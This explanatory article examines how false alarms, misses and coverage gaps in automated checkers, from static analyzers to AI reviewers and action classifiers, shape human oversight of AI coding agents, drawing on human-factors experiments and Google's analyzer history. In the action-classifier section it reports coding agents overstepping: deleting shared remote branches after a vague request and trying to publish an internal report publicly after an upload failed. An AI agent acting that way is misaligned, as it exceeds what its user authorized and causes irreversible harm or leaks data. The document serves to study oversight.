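# How imperfect automated checkers shape human trust in AI coding agents

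## What is an automated checker, and how can it be wrong?

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out software tasks by planning steps, editing files, running commands and using other tools. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The person who sets the task is usually responsible for the result, but may not have time to read everything the agent wrote. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) warn that agents quickly produce more code than people can thoroughly oversee. People therefore rely on automated checkers, which are programs that judge code, or a command an agent is about to run, and return a warning, a pass or a block.

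Automated checkers make mistakes. They flag correct code, let faulty code through and leave part of the work unchecked. Developers knew this from older tools, and pilots and nurses knew it from their own alarms. Researchers have long studied how such mistakes in warning systems change what people check, accept and ignore. The question is more pressing with coding agents, because a developer who did not write the code knows less about it and so depends more on the checker's verdict.

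### The agent's code and the agent's actions

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a loop in which the agent gathers context, takes action and verifies the result. Told to fix some failing tests, the agent might run them, read the error output, find, read and edit the relevant source files, and run the tests again. A longer task can take dozens of such steps, each depending on the result of the last. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) counts a system as a software agent only if it plans and acts on its own toward a user's goal, using tools and interacting with its environment. This definition excludes tools that only complete lines of code as the developer types.

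Autocompletion produces only text for the user to judge. Dhanorkar and colleagues point out that an agent's user must assess its actions as well as its output. For example, a developer may be happy with the finished code but discover that the agent deleted a shared database while writing it.

Bad code and bad actions also differ in when they must be checked. Faulty code does no harm until somebody runs it, and Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so the user can undo the edit. A check on code can therefore wait until the developer proposes to merge the change into the main codebase. Snapshots don't cover remote databases or deployments, so a check on an action has to come before the command runs. Claude Code long relied on the permission prompt for this check, which asks the user to approve one action before it runs. Users nearly always approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode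 is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated check would take over from the prompt by default for new sessions on the company's individual and team plans.

### Four kinds of checker

A static analyzer is a program that looks for faults in source code without running it. In a book chapter about its own analyzers, Google gives the example of a line of Java that computes a hash, a number that a program derives from an object's data so that it can find the object quickly. The line, `f ^ (f >>> 32)`, is meant for a 64-bit field. It shifts the field right by 32 places and combines the shifted copy with the original using bitwise exclusive-or. If the field has only 32 bits, the shift does nothing, so the line combines the field with itself and always gets zero. The program still compiles and runs, but its hash ignores one of its inputs. Google's analyzer Error Prone flags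 the line.

A test, by contrast, runs the code. It feeds a known input to a small part of the program and compares the output with an expected result. Bender's *Testing Overview* gives the example of a calculator that must subtract 5 from 2 and return −3; if it returns anything else, the test fails. Hundreds or thousands of such tests make up a test suite, which either lists the failures or reports that everything passed.

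An AI reviewer is a language model, or several working together, that reads a proposed change and comments on it as a colleague would. In a sample finding from the documentation of Anthropic's *Code Review*, the reviewer reports a problem labeled "Important" at line 142 of a file that handles login sessions. If the program renews a user's login at the same moment that the user logs out, the session may stay active. When the reviewer finds nothing, the developer gets a notice that it detected no issues.

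The last kind, the action classifier, screens an agent's commands before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* takes its examples from a log of real incidents. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel lines of work on the same code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a delete command. The classifier would block this command because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another case, which Anthropic reports from its own offices, an upload to an internal drive failed, so the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and the classifier blocked it.

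Whether any of these verdicts is wrong depends on a standard of what is right, and that standard differs between checkers. The subtraction test can be checked against arithmetic, but many tests encode only what their author believed the program should do, and the author can be mistaken. The action classifier's standard is what the user meant to permit. A delete command that is harmless after a precise request is dangerous after a vague one, so nobody can label the command from its text alone. Anthropic settles doubtful cases by instructing the classifier to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise.

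### Noisy checking and partial checking

A checker can fail by returning a wrong verdict on something it examined, or by never examining it. The first kind of failure is noise. In test suites, noise often comes from flaky tests, which pass on some runs and fail on others though the code hasn't changed, and brittle tests, which specify the expected result so narrowly that an unrelated change breaks them. AI reviewers also produce noise. Trębacz and colleagues observe that they can misread what the developer was trying to do and report a deliberate choice as a bug.

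Partial checking is harder to notice. Coverage is how much of the work, or how many kinds of fault, a checker examines at all, and all four kinds of checker have gaps in it. Almost all the analyzers that Google describes examine one function at a time, so they can't detect a fault that arises only between two functions. The AI reviewer in Anthropic's documentation leaves out formatting and missing tests by default, and a team can tell it to skip whole folders, such as those that hold machine-generated code. File reads and edits inside the project folder go ahead without being sent to the action classifier, on the reasoning that developers can review edits later through version control.

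Code coverage is the percentage of a program's lines that a test suite executes, so a suite that executes 90 of 100 lines has 90% coverage. Bender cautions that this figure records only that a line ran, not what happened as a result. A test that called the calculator's subtraction function without checking the answer would execute every line of that function, and would pass whether the calculator returned −3 or 3,000.

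The gaps are dangerous because unexamined work can look like approved work. If a run of the AI reviewer hits an internal error or its time limit, it posts no findings, does not retry and does not block the merge. The check's title shows that the review failed, but the rest of the page looks much as it does after a clean review.

### Verdict against truth

For the items that a checker does examine, there are four possible outcomes.

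| | The item is faulty or dangerous | The item is sound |
|---|---|---|
| The checker raises an alarm | True alarm | False alarm (false positive) |
| The checker passes the item | Miss (false negative) | Correct pass |

Five ratios follow from the table, and the whole subject depends on keeping them apart.

- Recall is the share of faulty items that the checker flags, that is, true alarms divided by the sum of true alarms and misses. One minus recall is the miss rate.
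- The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the checker flags.
- Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of alarms that are correct.
- Negative predictive value is the share of passed items that are in fact sound.
- The base rate is the share of all items that are faulty or dangerous before any check.

Recall is the share of faulty code that triggers an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound code that does. A developer using a checker sees its verdict but doesn't know whether the code is faulty. The developer therefore needs precision, the share of alarms that point to real faults, or, when the checker passed the change, negative predictive value, the share of passed changes that are sound.

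A false-alarm rate of 5% means that a checker flags 5% of the cases that have no problem. People often misread it as the share of alarms that are false, which can be a very different number. Published figures add to the confusion because "false positive rate" has no single meaning in practice. Anthropic uses it for the share of harmless actions that the classifier blocks. Google's "effective false positive" is a warning after which the developer took no positive action, so a rate based on it would be a share of warnings.

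A checker can be right about almost every change it passes and still be wrong about most of the changes it flags. Suppose an agent produces 10,000 changes, 1% of them faulty, and a checker examines them all with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. It flags 90 of the 100 faulty changes and misses 10. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 sound changes and passes the other 9,405. The developer receives 585 alarms, of which 90 are correct, so precision is about 15%. Of the 9,415 changes that passed, 9,405 are sound, so the negative predictive value is about 99.9%.

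Nothing is wrong with the checker in this story. Its alarms are mostly false because sound changes outnumber faulty ones by 99 to 1, so that even a small share of them makes a large pile. In symbols, with *r* for recall, *f* for the false-alarm rate and *b* for the base rate:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The same checker might instead be run on a batch in which 20% of the changes are faulty, as could happen when an agent works on unfamiliar code.

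| | Base rate 1% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes | 100 | 2,000 |
| True alarms | 90 | 1,800 |
| Misses | 10 | 200 |
| False alarms | 495 | 400 |
| Correct passes | 9,405 | 7,600 |
| Precision | 15.4% | 81.8% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.9% | 97.4% |

Precision has gone from about one in seven to better than four in five, with no alteration to the checker. A quick way to see why is to work in odds. An alarm multiplies the odds of a fault by *r*/*f*, here 0.90/0.05 = 18. Starting from odds of 1 to 99 that gives 18 to 99, and starting from 1 to 4 it gives 18 to 4. (The calculation assumes that recall and the false-alarm rate stay put when the base rate moves. They may not, since a batch with more faults may also have different kinds of fault in it.)

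A high negative predictive value can be misleading when few changes are faulty. The checker scores 99.9% on the first batch, but a checker that passed everything would score 99%, because 99% of those changes are sound. The real checker lowers the risk that a passed change is faulty from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 940. In the second batch, it lowers that risk from 1 in 5 to about 1 in 39, but 200 of the changes it passes are still faulty.

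None of these ratios reflects gaps in coverage. Suppose the checker skips 2,000 of the changes in the 1% batch, and that these are faulty at the same rate as the rest. It examines the other 8,000 changes, 80 of them faulty, and catches 72 of the faults. Recall on the examined changes is still 90% and precision is still 15.4%, but 28 faults now get through instead of 10, and 20 of them are in changes the checker never examined.

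### Moving the alarm threshold

Many checkers produce something like a suspicion score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more faults but also flags more sound items, and raising it does the reverse. The figures below are for the same batch with the 1% base rate. They are invented, but the pattern is the usual one.

| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Misses | Precision |
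|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 15% | 98 | 1,485 | 2 | 6% |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 90 | 495 | 10 | 15% |
| High | 60% | 1% | 60 | 99 | 40 | 38% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 30 more faults but adds 396 false alarms, about 13 for each extra fault caught. Lowering it from middle to low catches only eight more faults and adds about 124 false alarms for each. A better checker can reduce both missed faults and false alarms, but adjusting the threshold of a given checker reduces one only by increasing the other.

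When the checker is a language model, written instructions can set its threshold. Trębacz and colleagues give their reviewer guidelines that range from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible. Anthropic's action classifier has two stages with different thresholds. The first is fast and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Whatever it flags goes to a slower second stage, which reasons about the case before giving a final verdict. The second stage removes many of the false alarms but lets a few more dangerous actions through.

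Where the threshold belongs depends on what each outcome costs. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of showing a finding to a developer as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

As a hypothetical example, catching a fault might save 120 minutes, verifying a finding might take 10, and a false alarm might waste another 5 by interrupting the developer. A finding is then worth showing if its chance of being correct exceeds 15/125, or 12%. The developer would do better with the high threshold, despite its 40 misses, than with the middle one. The middle threshold's 15% precision is an average over strong and weak findings, and of the 426 alarms it adds to those from the high threshold, only 30 (7%) are correct. If the fault is a command that would wipe out 50 hours of work, the required chance falls to about 0.5%, and even the low threshold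 is worthwhile. This is a fair reason to set a classifier that guards against destructive commands more cautiously than a reviewer that comments on code.

The sum does assume that a person gives the five-hundredth alarm the same ten minutes as the first.

### Trust and what people do

Whether people keep giving alarms that attention is a question about behaviour, which research on automation separates from trust. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent (for them, a machine or another person) will help achieve someone's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust guides what people do with a machine but does not completely determine it. Operators may trust an automated system but leave it off because switching it on takes too long. Conversely, a developer who thinks little of an AI reviewer may still merge code because the reviewer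 found no problems and the release is due in an hour. That developer would report distrust in a survey even though the merge log showed reliance on the tool.

Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes two responses to a warning system. Compliance is acting on an alarm, such as by opening the flagged line, fixing it, or stopping the command. Reliance is leaving an item alone because the checker is silent or reports a pass. (Lee and See use "reliance" more broadly, for any use of the automation.) In principle, compliance should depend on precision, the chance that an alarm is right, and reliance should depend on negative predictive value, the chance that silence or a pass is right.

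Over-reliance means accepting a checker's or an agent's output with less scrutiny than its error rate calls for. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats it as a behaviour, typically unintentional, that results from misplaced trust or expectations. Lee and See call the underlying attitude overtrust, meaning trust that exceeds what the system can do. Trębacz and colleagues say that teams would be over-relying on their reviewer if they treated a clean review as a guarantee of safety, when it is one layer of defence among several. How much checking is enough depends on the agent and on what the change affects, such as a help page or the payment system. Merging every passed change unread carries a risk of about 1 in 940 per change in the first batch above and 1 in 39 in the second, so the same habit may be sensible with one agent and reckless with another.

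Alarm fatigue is the decline in people's attention to alarms or prompts after many of them have needed no action. The name comes largely from hospitals. *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes busy workers who become desensitized to safety alerts and so ignore them or fail to respond properly. Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" when the alerts are permission prompts.

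Researchers often look for fatigue in the override rate, the share of alarms that people dismiss or proceed despite. A high rate can also come from correctly dismissing false alarms. In the first batch above, a developer who judged every alarm perfectly would dismiss 495 of 585, an override rate of 85%. In the second batch, the same developer would dismiss 18%. A developer who dismissed 85% of the first batch at random would have the same override rate as the perfect judge, but would dismiss about 76 of the 90 true alarms. Distinguishing these two developers requires checking which of the dismissed alarms were real.

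## How do false alarms and misses change what people do?

Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance implies that false alarms and misses should each affect only one of these responses. False alarms lower a checker's precision, so they should make people slower to act on its alarms and more willing to ignore them. Misses lower its negative predictive value, so they should make people look for faults themselves while the checker is silent. For example, a tenant who has sat through forty false fire alarms has good reason to take the next one less seriously, but no reason to doubt that the detector would go off in a real fire.

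Psychologists usually test this by giving people two jobs at once: a task that needs constant attention, such as steering with a joystick, and watching for faults with the help of an automated aid, which plays the role of a checker. People who stop trusting that no alarm means no fault have to keep glancing at the fault display, and their steering gets worse. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a University of Michigan dissertation, describes an early test by Dixon and Wickens in a flight simulator. The aid caught ten system failures and made either five false alarms or five misses. The two kinds of error had largely separate effects, as Meyer predicted, but five errors are too few to reveal a small spillover.

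### One kind of error at a time

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, ran a similar test with many more errors. They paid 32 undergraduates to hold a drifting target in place with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The needle swung constantly, and the student had to work out its current value and press a key if it left a safe range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800. After 20 practice trials, each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, half of which contained a fault. The screen flashed green or red after each trial to show whether the student had been right.

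One group worked without an aid. The others heard a voice alert that either made no errors, gave 32 false alarms, or missed 32 faults. The researchers told them in advance which kind of error to expect. The predictive values below are calculated from the counts.

| Aid | Faults flagged | False alarms | Precision | Negative predictive value | Students' sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 3.03 |
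| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 | 56% | 100% | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 40 | 0 | 100% | 56% | 2.61 |

Sensitivity (d′) measures how well someone tells faults from non-faults, regardless of which way they lean when unsure. It equals z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. For someone equally prone to misses and false alarms, a d′ of 3.03 corresponds to about 93.5% correct answers, and 2.04 to about 85%.

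Students with the perfect aid did slightly better than students with no aid, but the difference could be chance. Students whose aid gave false alarms did clearly worse than the unaided group, even though the aid flagged every fault. Students whose aid missed faults did not differ reliably from the unaided group. Each faulty aid was wrong on 32 of 80 trials, one only through false alarms and the other only through misses. Neither offered more information than the other, so the difference in performance came from how students used them.

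Dixon and colleagues also counted how often students' answers agreed with the aid.

| Aid | Alarm, real fault | Silence, no fault | Alarm, no fault | Silence, real fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 96% | 93% | – | – |
| Prone to false alarms | 93% | 92% | 35% | – |
| Prone to misses | 100% | 82% | – | 5% |

Students caught 95% of the faults that their aid had missed, but accepted 35% of the false alarms. Multiplying these rates by the number of trials gives about 15 wrong answers per student with the first faulty aid and about 9 with the second. Of the 15 wrong answers with the first aid, 11 came from believing a false alarm.

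Students with the false-alarm aid were also slow to respond to real alarms. They took 1.69 seconds, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with the perfect aid and 0.91 seconds for students with no aid. Dixon and colleagues infer that they were double-checking the gauge before agreeing with the alarm. Misses did not slow responses in this way. Students whose aid missed most faults responded to its rare alarms in 0.37 seconds. Both results fit Meyer's prediction.

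The prediction failed for reliance. The false-alarm aid never missed a fault, so its users could safely have ignored the gauge until the alert sounded. Yet even before any alert, they steered worse than students with the perfect aid, a sign that they were still giving attention to the gauge. The agreement table hardly shows this loss of reliance, since both groups accepted correct silence at nearly the same rate.

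Dixon and colleagues offer three possible reasons. First, the alert sounded on 72 of the 80 trials, and so many interruptions may have disrupted steering overall. Second, false alarms are more noticeable than misses, because a student who checks the gauge sees at once that the alarm was wrong but may not notice a miss until the trial ends. People may then decide that the aid is bad without separating its two kinds of error. Third, students may have been reading the gauge early to be ready for the next alert. The researchers doubt this explanation because decisions took longer, not less time.

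Reading the gauge early would have been sensible, though, because students needed to read it almost every time anyway. An alert came on nine trials out of ten and was right only slightly more than half the time. Users of a checker that stays silent on most changes don't have that reason to look early. The groups were also small, with eight students each, and the researchers dropped one student from the miss-prone group for unusually poor steering.

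### Both kinds of error together

Each faulty aid in that experiment made only one kind of error, which is unusual. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler gave 60 students an aid that made both kinds. The students saw blurred grids of nine digits for two seconds each and had to say whether each grid contained a 3, as half of them did. In the aided blocks, a red or green cue appeared first, meaning "threat" or "no threat". For two groups, the aid's precision was 90%, and its negative predictive value was 75% for one group and 95% for the other. For the other two groups, its negative predictive value was 90%, and its precision was 75% for one and 95% for the other.

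They measured how far each cue moved a student's threshold for reporting a target. The threshold is c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], and a higher value means the student needs more evidence before reporting one. Compliance was the drop in c after a red cue, and reliance was the rise in c after a green one, both compared with blocks without cues.

Students' compliance with red cues stayed much the same whether green cues were right 75% or 95% of the time, but their reliance on green cues depended on how precise the red cues were. They relaxed after a green cue when red cues were 95% precise, but gave green cues no weight when red cues were 75% precise, even though 90% of green cues were correct in both groups.

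This supports the asymmetry that Dixon and colleagues found, at least in behaviour. The journal version, *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, 2014), reports the same pattern in response times but no significant spillover in students' own estimates. The evidence that misses don't affect compliance is weaker, because it rests on finding no significant difference between two groups of 15.

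The experiment also counts against the idea that false alarms make people rely less on an aid's all-clears merely because false alarms are easier to notice than misses. Students saw a cue on every trial and learned immediately afterwards whether they had been right, so both errors were equally visible. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear missing a target more than raising a false alarm. Any doubt about the aid would then make them stop relying on its all-clears first.

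Another experiment complicates the case against false alarms, because people reacted far more strongly to a few extra misses than to many extra false alarms. Gérard and Manzey, whose work Schuler summarizes, had people run a simulated chemical plant. When the share of alarms that were correct fell from 90% to 70%, people acted on alarms without checking about a quarter less often. When the share of all-clears that were correct fell from just 98% to 93%, unchecked acceptance of all-clears dropped by as much.

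In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe found that pilots did better with an alert that gave more false alarms and fewer misses. Student pilots steered while watching a traffic display for aircraft on a collision course. Two groups of 12 had alerts that made 20 errors in 80 encounters. One alert made ten misses and ten false alarms, and the other made four misses and 16 false alarms. Pilots with the second alert were much better at telling conflicts from safe encounters (d′ of 3.38 against 1.89), and they also steered better. When steering was easy, they responded to the alert more slowly, which may have helped because a conflict becomes clearer as the aircraft get closer. But Wickens and Colcombe say they can't explain the size of the improvement.

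Their false-alarm-prone alert still had a precision of about 70%, and they warn against extending the result to systems with precision well below 50%. Dixon and colleagues' aid had a precision of 56% and raised a false alarm on 80% of the trials without a fault. A moderate bias towards false alarms can therefore be worthwhile, but very frequent false alarms damage both responses.

### When is an aid worse than none?

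Wickens and Dixon looked for the point at which an imperfect aid stops helping. As Schuler recounts, they collected 35 data points from 20 studies and compared people's performance with and without an aid. Reliability, the share of the aid's verdicts that are correct, explained 41% of the variation. The benefit disappeared at a reliability of about 70%, and below that people diagnosed faults less accurately than they did without the aid. They tended to keep up their performance on their other task and let their diagnosis get worse.

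Later experiments broadly fit the 70% mark. Dixon and colleagues' faulty aids were both 60% reliable, and neither helped. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, found that aids with 85% and 96% reliability improved people's ability to tell signals from noise. But the mark can't be constant, because whether an aid helps depends on how well its user does alone. In Wiczorek and colleagues' experiment, the cue with 75% precision was right on about 81% of trials. By the second half of the session, students who had one predictive value at 75% did no better with cues than without them (d′ of 1.46 and 1.41), although always following the cue would have given 1.93.

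The 70% rule fails for another reason when applied to code. Faults were common in most of these experiments, so reliability depended on both alarms and silences. When faults are rare, it depends mostly on how often the checker stays silent on correct code. In the batch where 1% of changes are faulty, the checker from the earlier example gives the correct verdict on about 95% of all changes. That is well above 70%, even though 85% of its alarms are false.

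Schuler's own meta-analysis avoids this by treating alarms and silence separately. It combines 22 studies in which people did a second task alongside the aided one, and distinguishes following the aid blindly from cross-checking it against the raw data. Blind compliance with alarms rose by about seven points for each ten-point rise in precision, and blind reliance on silence rose by about nine points for each ten-point rise in negative predictive value. For the same increases, cross-checking fell by about five points for alarms and nine for silence. People switch from mostly checking to mostly following at a precision of about 70% for alarms and a negative predictive value of about 60% for silence. These thresholds are rough because the cross-checking estimates come from only three articles for alarms and two for silence.

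If the 70% precision figure for alarms also applied to code, a checker with 90% recall would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.4% when 1% of changes are faulty. The checker in the example has a false-alarm rate of 5%.

Averages like these can hide differences between people. Some people match how often they follow alarms to how often the alarms are right, so they follow about 70% of alarms that are right 70% of the time. This pattern, called probability matching, is a poor strategy without further information. Following every alarm gives 70% correct answers, while following a random 70% and rejecting the rest gives only 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Many other people follow or ignore nearly every alarm. In experiments by Manzey and colleagues that Schuler describes, precision ranged from 10% to 90%, and participants at first had no way to check an alarm. Most either followed at least nine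 alarms in ten or ignored at least nine in ten, and participants ignored nearly all alarms only where precision was 50% or lower.

Far fewer participants ignored alarms once they could look at the underlying data, even when looking took more effort. More ignored them again when the researchers made the other task more demanding. A developer can nearly always open the flagged line, but a release due in an hour is a competing task that could lead them to ignore the warning.

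### Complacency and the first failure

Better checkers reduce these problems but create complacency, in which people monitor an automated system too little and so overlook its failures. In their research review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention, affects experts as well as novices, and persists despite simple practice.

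People are complacent only when they monitor less than the risk warrants. A missed failure alone does not prove complacency, because checking less is often the right response to a good system. In the 1% batch, about 1 in 940 of the changes that pass the checker is faulty. If each change takes ten minutes to read, a developer who recognizes every fault would spend about 157 hours reading passed changes for each one found, so skipping most of that work may be sensible.

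An aid's first failure after a long period of working correctly is particularly dangerous. People are most likely to overlook it or respond slowly because they don't expect it, and once they notice it they monitor more closely. Researchers call this the first-failure effect. It helps explain why the students in Dixon and colleagues' study caught 95% of their aid's misses. The researchers had warned them, and the aid missed four out of every five faults, so they expected misses. We can therefore infer little from their success about a developer whose AI reviewer has been right for six months.

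Bad experiences also change behaviour faster than good ones. Schuler describes a study by Hutchinson and colleagues in which people classified vessels with an aid whose reliability moved between 55% and 95%. Participants who started with the poor version increased their use slowly as it improved, while those who started with the good version cut back more sharply as it got worse. People can only make this correction if they find out that the aid was wrong. Participants were told after every trial, but a fault in merged code may stay hidden for months.

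### Rare faults are easier to miss

Even people who examine everything miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a visual search experiment prompted by concern about airport baggage screening, Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, and misses rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports the same weakness in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, which analyzed millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport security, also found very poor detection of the rarest items.

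*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, found that people demand much more evidence before saying that a target is present when targets are rare. Their ability to tell targets from other objects stayed about the same, and professional experience made no reliable difference. The average shift may be somewhat inflated, since smaller studies reported larger effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data. Searchers also stop sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of baggage-screening research, describes people looking at fewer objects per image and answering "absent" faster when targets are rare.

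Feedback made the shift larger. People who learn after every search whether they were right keep finding out that nothing was there, and they come to expect it. Without feedback the shift shrinks, and in some sorting tasks it reverses, so that people begin to count doubtful examples as clear ones become rare. Caruso and colleagues therefore suspect that laboratory studies with constant feedback exaggerate the effect for many real jobs. Code review is probably one of them, because developers seldom learn quickly whether an approval was right.

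A checker makes this problem worse because catching faults makes them rarer in the code that people review. In the batch where 20% of changes are faulty, the 200 faults that the checker misses make up only about 1 in 39 of the passed changes. If a human reader missed 7% of those faults, 14 would survive, and if the reader missed 30%, 60 would. The 7% and 30% come from image searches and aren't estimates for code, but they show why a team that tests its reviewers on code full of faults can't assume they will perform as well on code that a good checker has passed. The same effect could also distort how developers handle alarms. If only 15% of alarms are real, a developer who keeps finding nothing may demand too much evidence before accepting a true one.

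### What carries over to code review

The laboratory tasks differ from code review in important ways. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, half of the 30-second trials contained a fault, and participants could check an alarm by glancing at a gauge. A developer may see one faulty change in a hundred and need ten minutes to investigate a warning.

The effect of false alarms on compliance should carry over best to developers. It appeared even where checking took almost no effort, and investigating a false alarm takes developers more effort. They will delay longer than a second or two, and more of them will probably dismiss alarms without reading them, as Manzey and colleagues' participants did when busy.

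The effect on reliance is less clear. When the students distrusted the aid's silence, they looked at the gauge more often, which made their steering somewhat less accurate. A developer who distrusted a checker's silence would have to read hundreds of lines that it had passed. Someone annoyed by false alarms might do that for a small change, but could just as easily switch the checker off or merge without reading. The experiments don't show which would happen, because none of them made checking take so much effort. Dixon and colleagues' students kept watching the gauge but still found faults less well than students with no aid, which is a reason to doubt that a noisy checker keeps people alert.

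Complacency and the rarity of faults may matter more in code review than they did in most experiments on automated aids. A useful checker leaves few faults behind, and its users have other work to do. Developers who find nothing wrong in hundreds of changes that the checker passed have little reason to expect a fault in the next one. Direct studies of developers are needed to show how often they then accept faulty code.

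## What happened when companies ran static analyzers on their developers' code?

Software companies were using static analyzers long before coding agents existed, and several have published how their developers responded to warnings that were sometimes wrong. Most of these accounts come from the people who built the analyzers, and few include anything like a control group. But they cover thousands of developers working under deadlines, who could usually ignore a warning and might lose hours on a false one.

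### FindBugs at Google

FindBugs is a static analyzer that searches Java code for known patterns of mistakes, such as using a value before checking whether it exists. In 2006, Google began running it every night on all its Java code and listing the results on a dashboard. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) reports that FindBugs found hundreds of bugs but few engineers looked at the list. Visiting a dashboard was not part of their normal work, and the list mixed new warnings with old ones.

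Google next had a small team read the warnings and file bug reports on the important ones. *Evaluating Static Analysis Defect Warnings On Production Software* (Ayewah, Pugh and colleagues, 2007) describes six months of this work, in which two engineers sorted the warnings. They judged that 193 of the 1,127 warnings described something that could not happen and another 127 were trivial. Developers fixed 518 of the remaining 807, or 64%.

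Two people could not keep this up across the whole company. In May 2009, Google set aside a week for hundreds of engineers to review FindBugs warnings. They reviewed 3,954 of the 9,473 outstanding warnings and filed bug reports on 1,746, but fixed only 640, or 16% of those they reviewed. Many of the warnings were correct but not worth spending time on.

Developers left some faults open partly because the faults were old. Ayewah and colleagues found that the faults developers fixed had been in the code for five months on average, while those they left open had been there for nine months. The author of old code may have moved to another project, the code may be due for removal, and it has usually been running without visible trouble. Changing it is also risky. Google gives the example of a warning about code that the program never uses. A developer who responds by adding a call to that code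 may make the program run something that nobody has ever tested.

In its last attempt to use FindBugs, Google ran it during code review and posted its warnings as comments on each proposed change. Developers could suppress false alarms and set a minimum confidence level for the warnings they saw. Google dropped this system in 2011, when it replaced its review tool. Developers had lost trust in FindBugs because of unhelpful warnings, and their personal settings meant that two people working on the same code could see different results. By 2014, only 35 Google developers used FindBugs from the command line, 20 of them just once.

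### When is a warning a false alarm?

FindBugs rarely misread the code. Ayewah and colleagues classified 379 of its more serious warnings about Java 6, a version of the Java software that Sun Microsystems had released to the public. Its precision depends heavily on what counts as a correct warning:

| Standard for a correct warning | Warnings that meet it | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| FindBugs analyzed the code correctly | 374 | 99% |
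| The fault would probably affect what the program does | 214 | 56% |
| The fault would probably have a substantial effect | 38 | 10% |

Some of the harmless warnings pointed to faulty code that programmers had written on purpose. One programmer had written an impossible conversion to make the program stop with an error, and had said so in a comment.

Google counts a warning as an "effective false positive" if the developer takes no positive action in response. For example, one of Google's analyzers flags Java code that calls `contains` on a table of keys and values, because programmers often think the method searches the keys when it actually searches the values. If the developer meant to search the values, the code is correct and the warning is wrong. Google still doesn't count an effective false positive if the developer switches to the clearer name `containsValue`. It does count one when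 an analyzer finds a real fault but the developer doesn't understand the warning and leaves the code alone.

The effective false-positive rate therefore measures how often developers don't act on a warning, whether or not the warning is correct. A rate of 5% doesn't imply a precision of 95%. The effective rate may still predict better than precision whether developers will keep reading warnings, because people who wrongly believe that a warning is false lose trust just as they would if it were false.

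Because Google treated misunderstood warnings as failures, it also made repairs that it might otherwise have missed. One check flagged calls that passed too many values to a text-formatting function. About once a week, a developer complained that the check had miscounted. The count was always correct, but the function accepted only `%s` placeholders and the developers were using other kinds. The team added that fact to the warning's text, and the complaints stopped.

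### Tricorder and the 10% ceiling

Google replaced these failed trials with Tricorder, a platform that runs many analyzers and shows their findings during code review (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, *Tricorder*, 2015). When a developer sends a change for review, some analyzers start immediately on the text of the changed files, while others wait until Google's systems have compiled the code. Even the slowest finish within a few minutes. Their findings appear as comments beside the code, where the author and the reviewer can see them. For most analyzers, Tricorder shows only findings on lines the developer changed.

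The reviewer can click "Please fix" to ask the author to deal with a finding. If the analyzer has suggested a correction, the author can apply it with a click. Either person can click "Not useful" and send a complaint to whoever maintains the analyzer. Google uses the clicks to score each analyzer:

not-useful rate = "Not useful" clicks / ("Not useful" + "Please fix" + "Apply fix" clicks)

An analyzer whose rate reaches 10% goes on probation, and its maintainer must show progress in fixing it. Above 25%, Google may switch it off at once, though the Tricorder team usually works with the maintainer first. One analyzer, which checks the explanatory comments in Java code, started on probation until its maintainer brought the rate below 10%. In week 24 of 2014, a new bug raised the rate sharply. The maintainer used the complaints to find the cause and released a fix in week 33, so developers saw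 the faulty warnings for about two months.

Before launching a new analyzer, Google also runs it on existing code and checks a sample of its findings by hand. Developers should feel that at least 90% of the findings point to a real issue. In a footnote, *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* says that its first author chose this threshold "somewhat arbitrarily" and that it seems to suit developers. Google is stricter with checks that stop code from compiling, which must have no effective false positives. It has given up on ordinary compiler warnings because developers ignored them.

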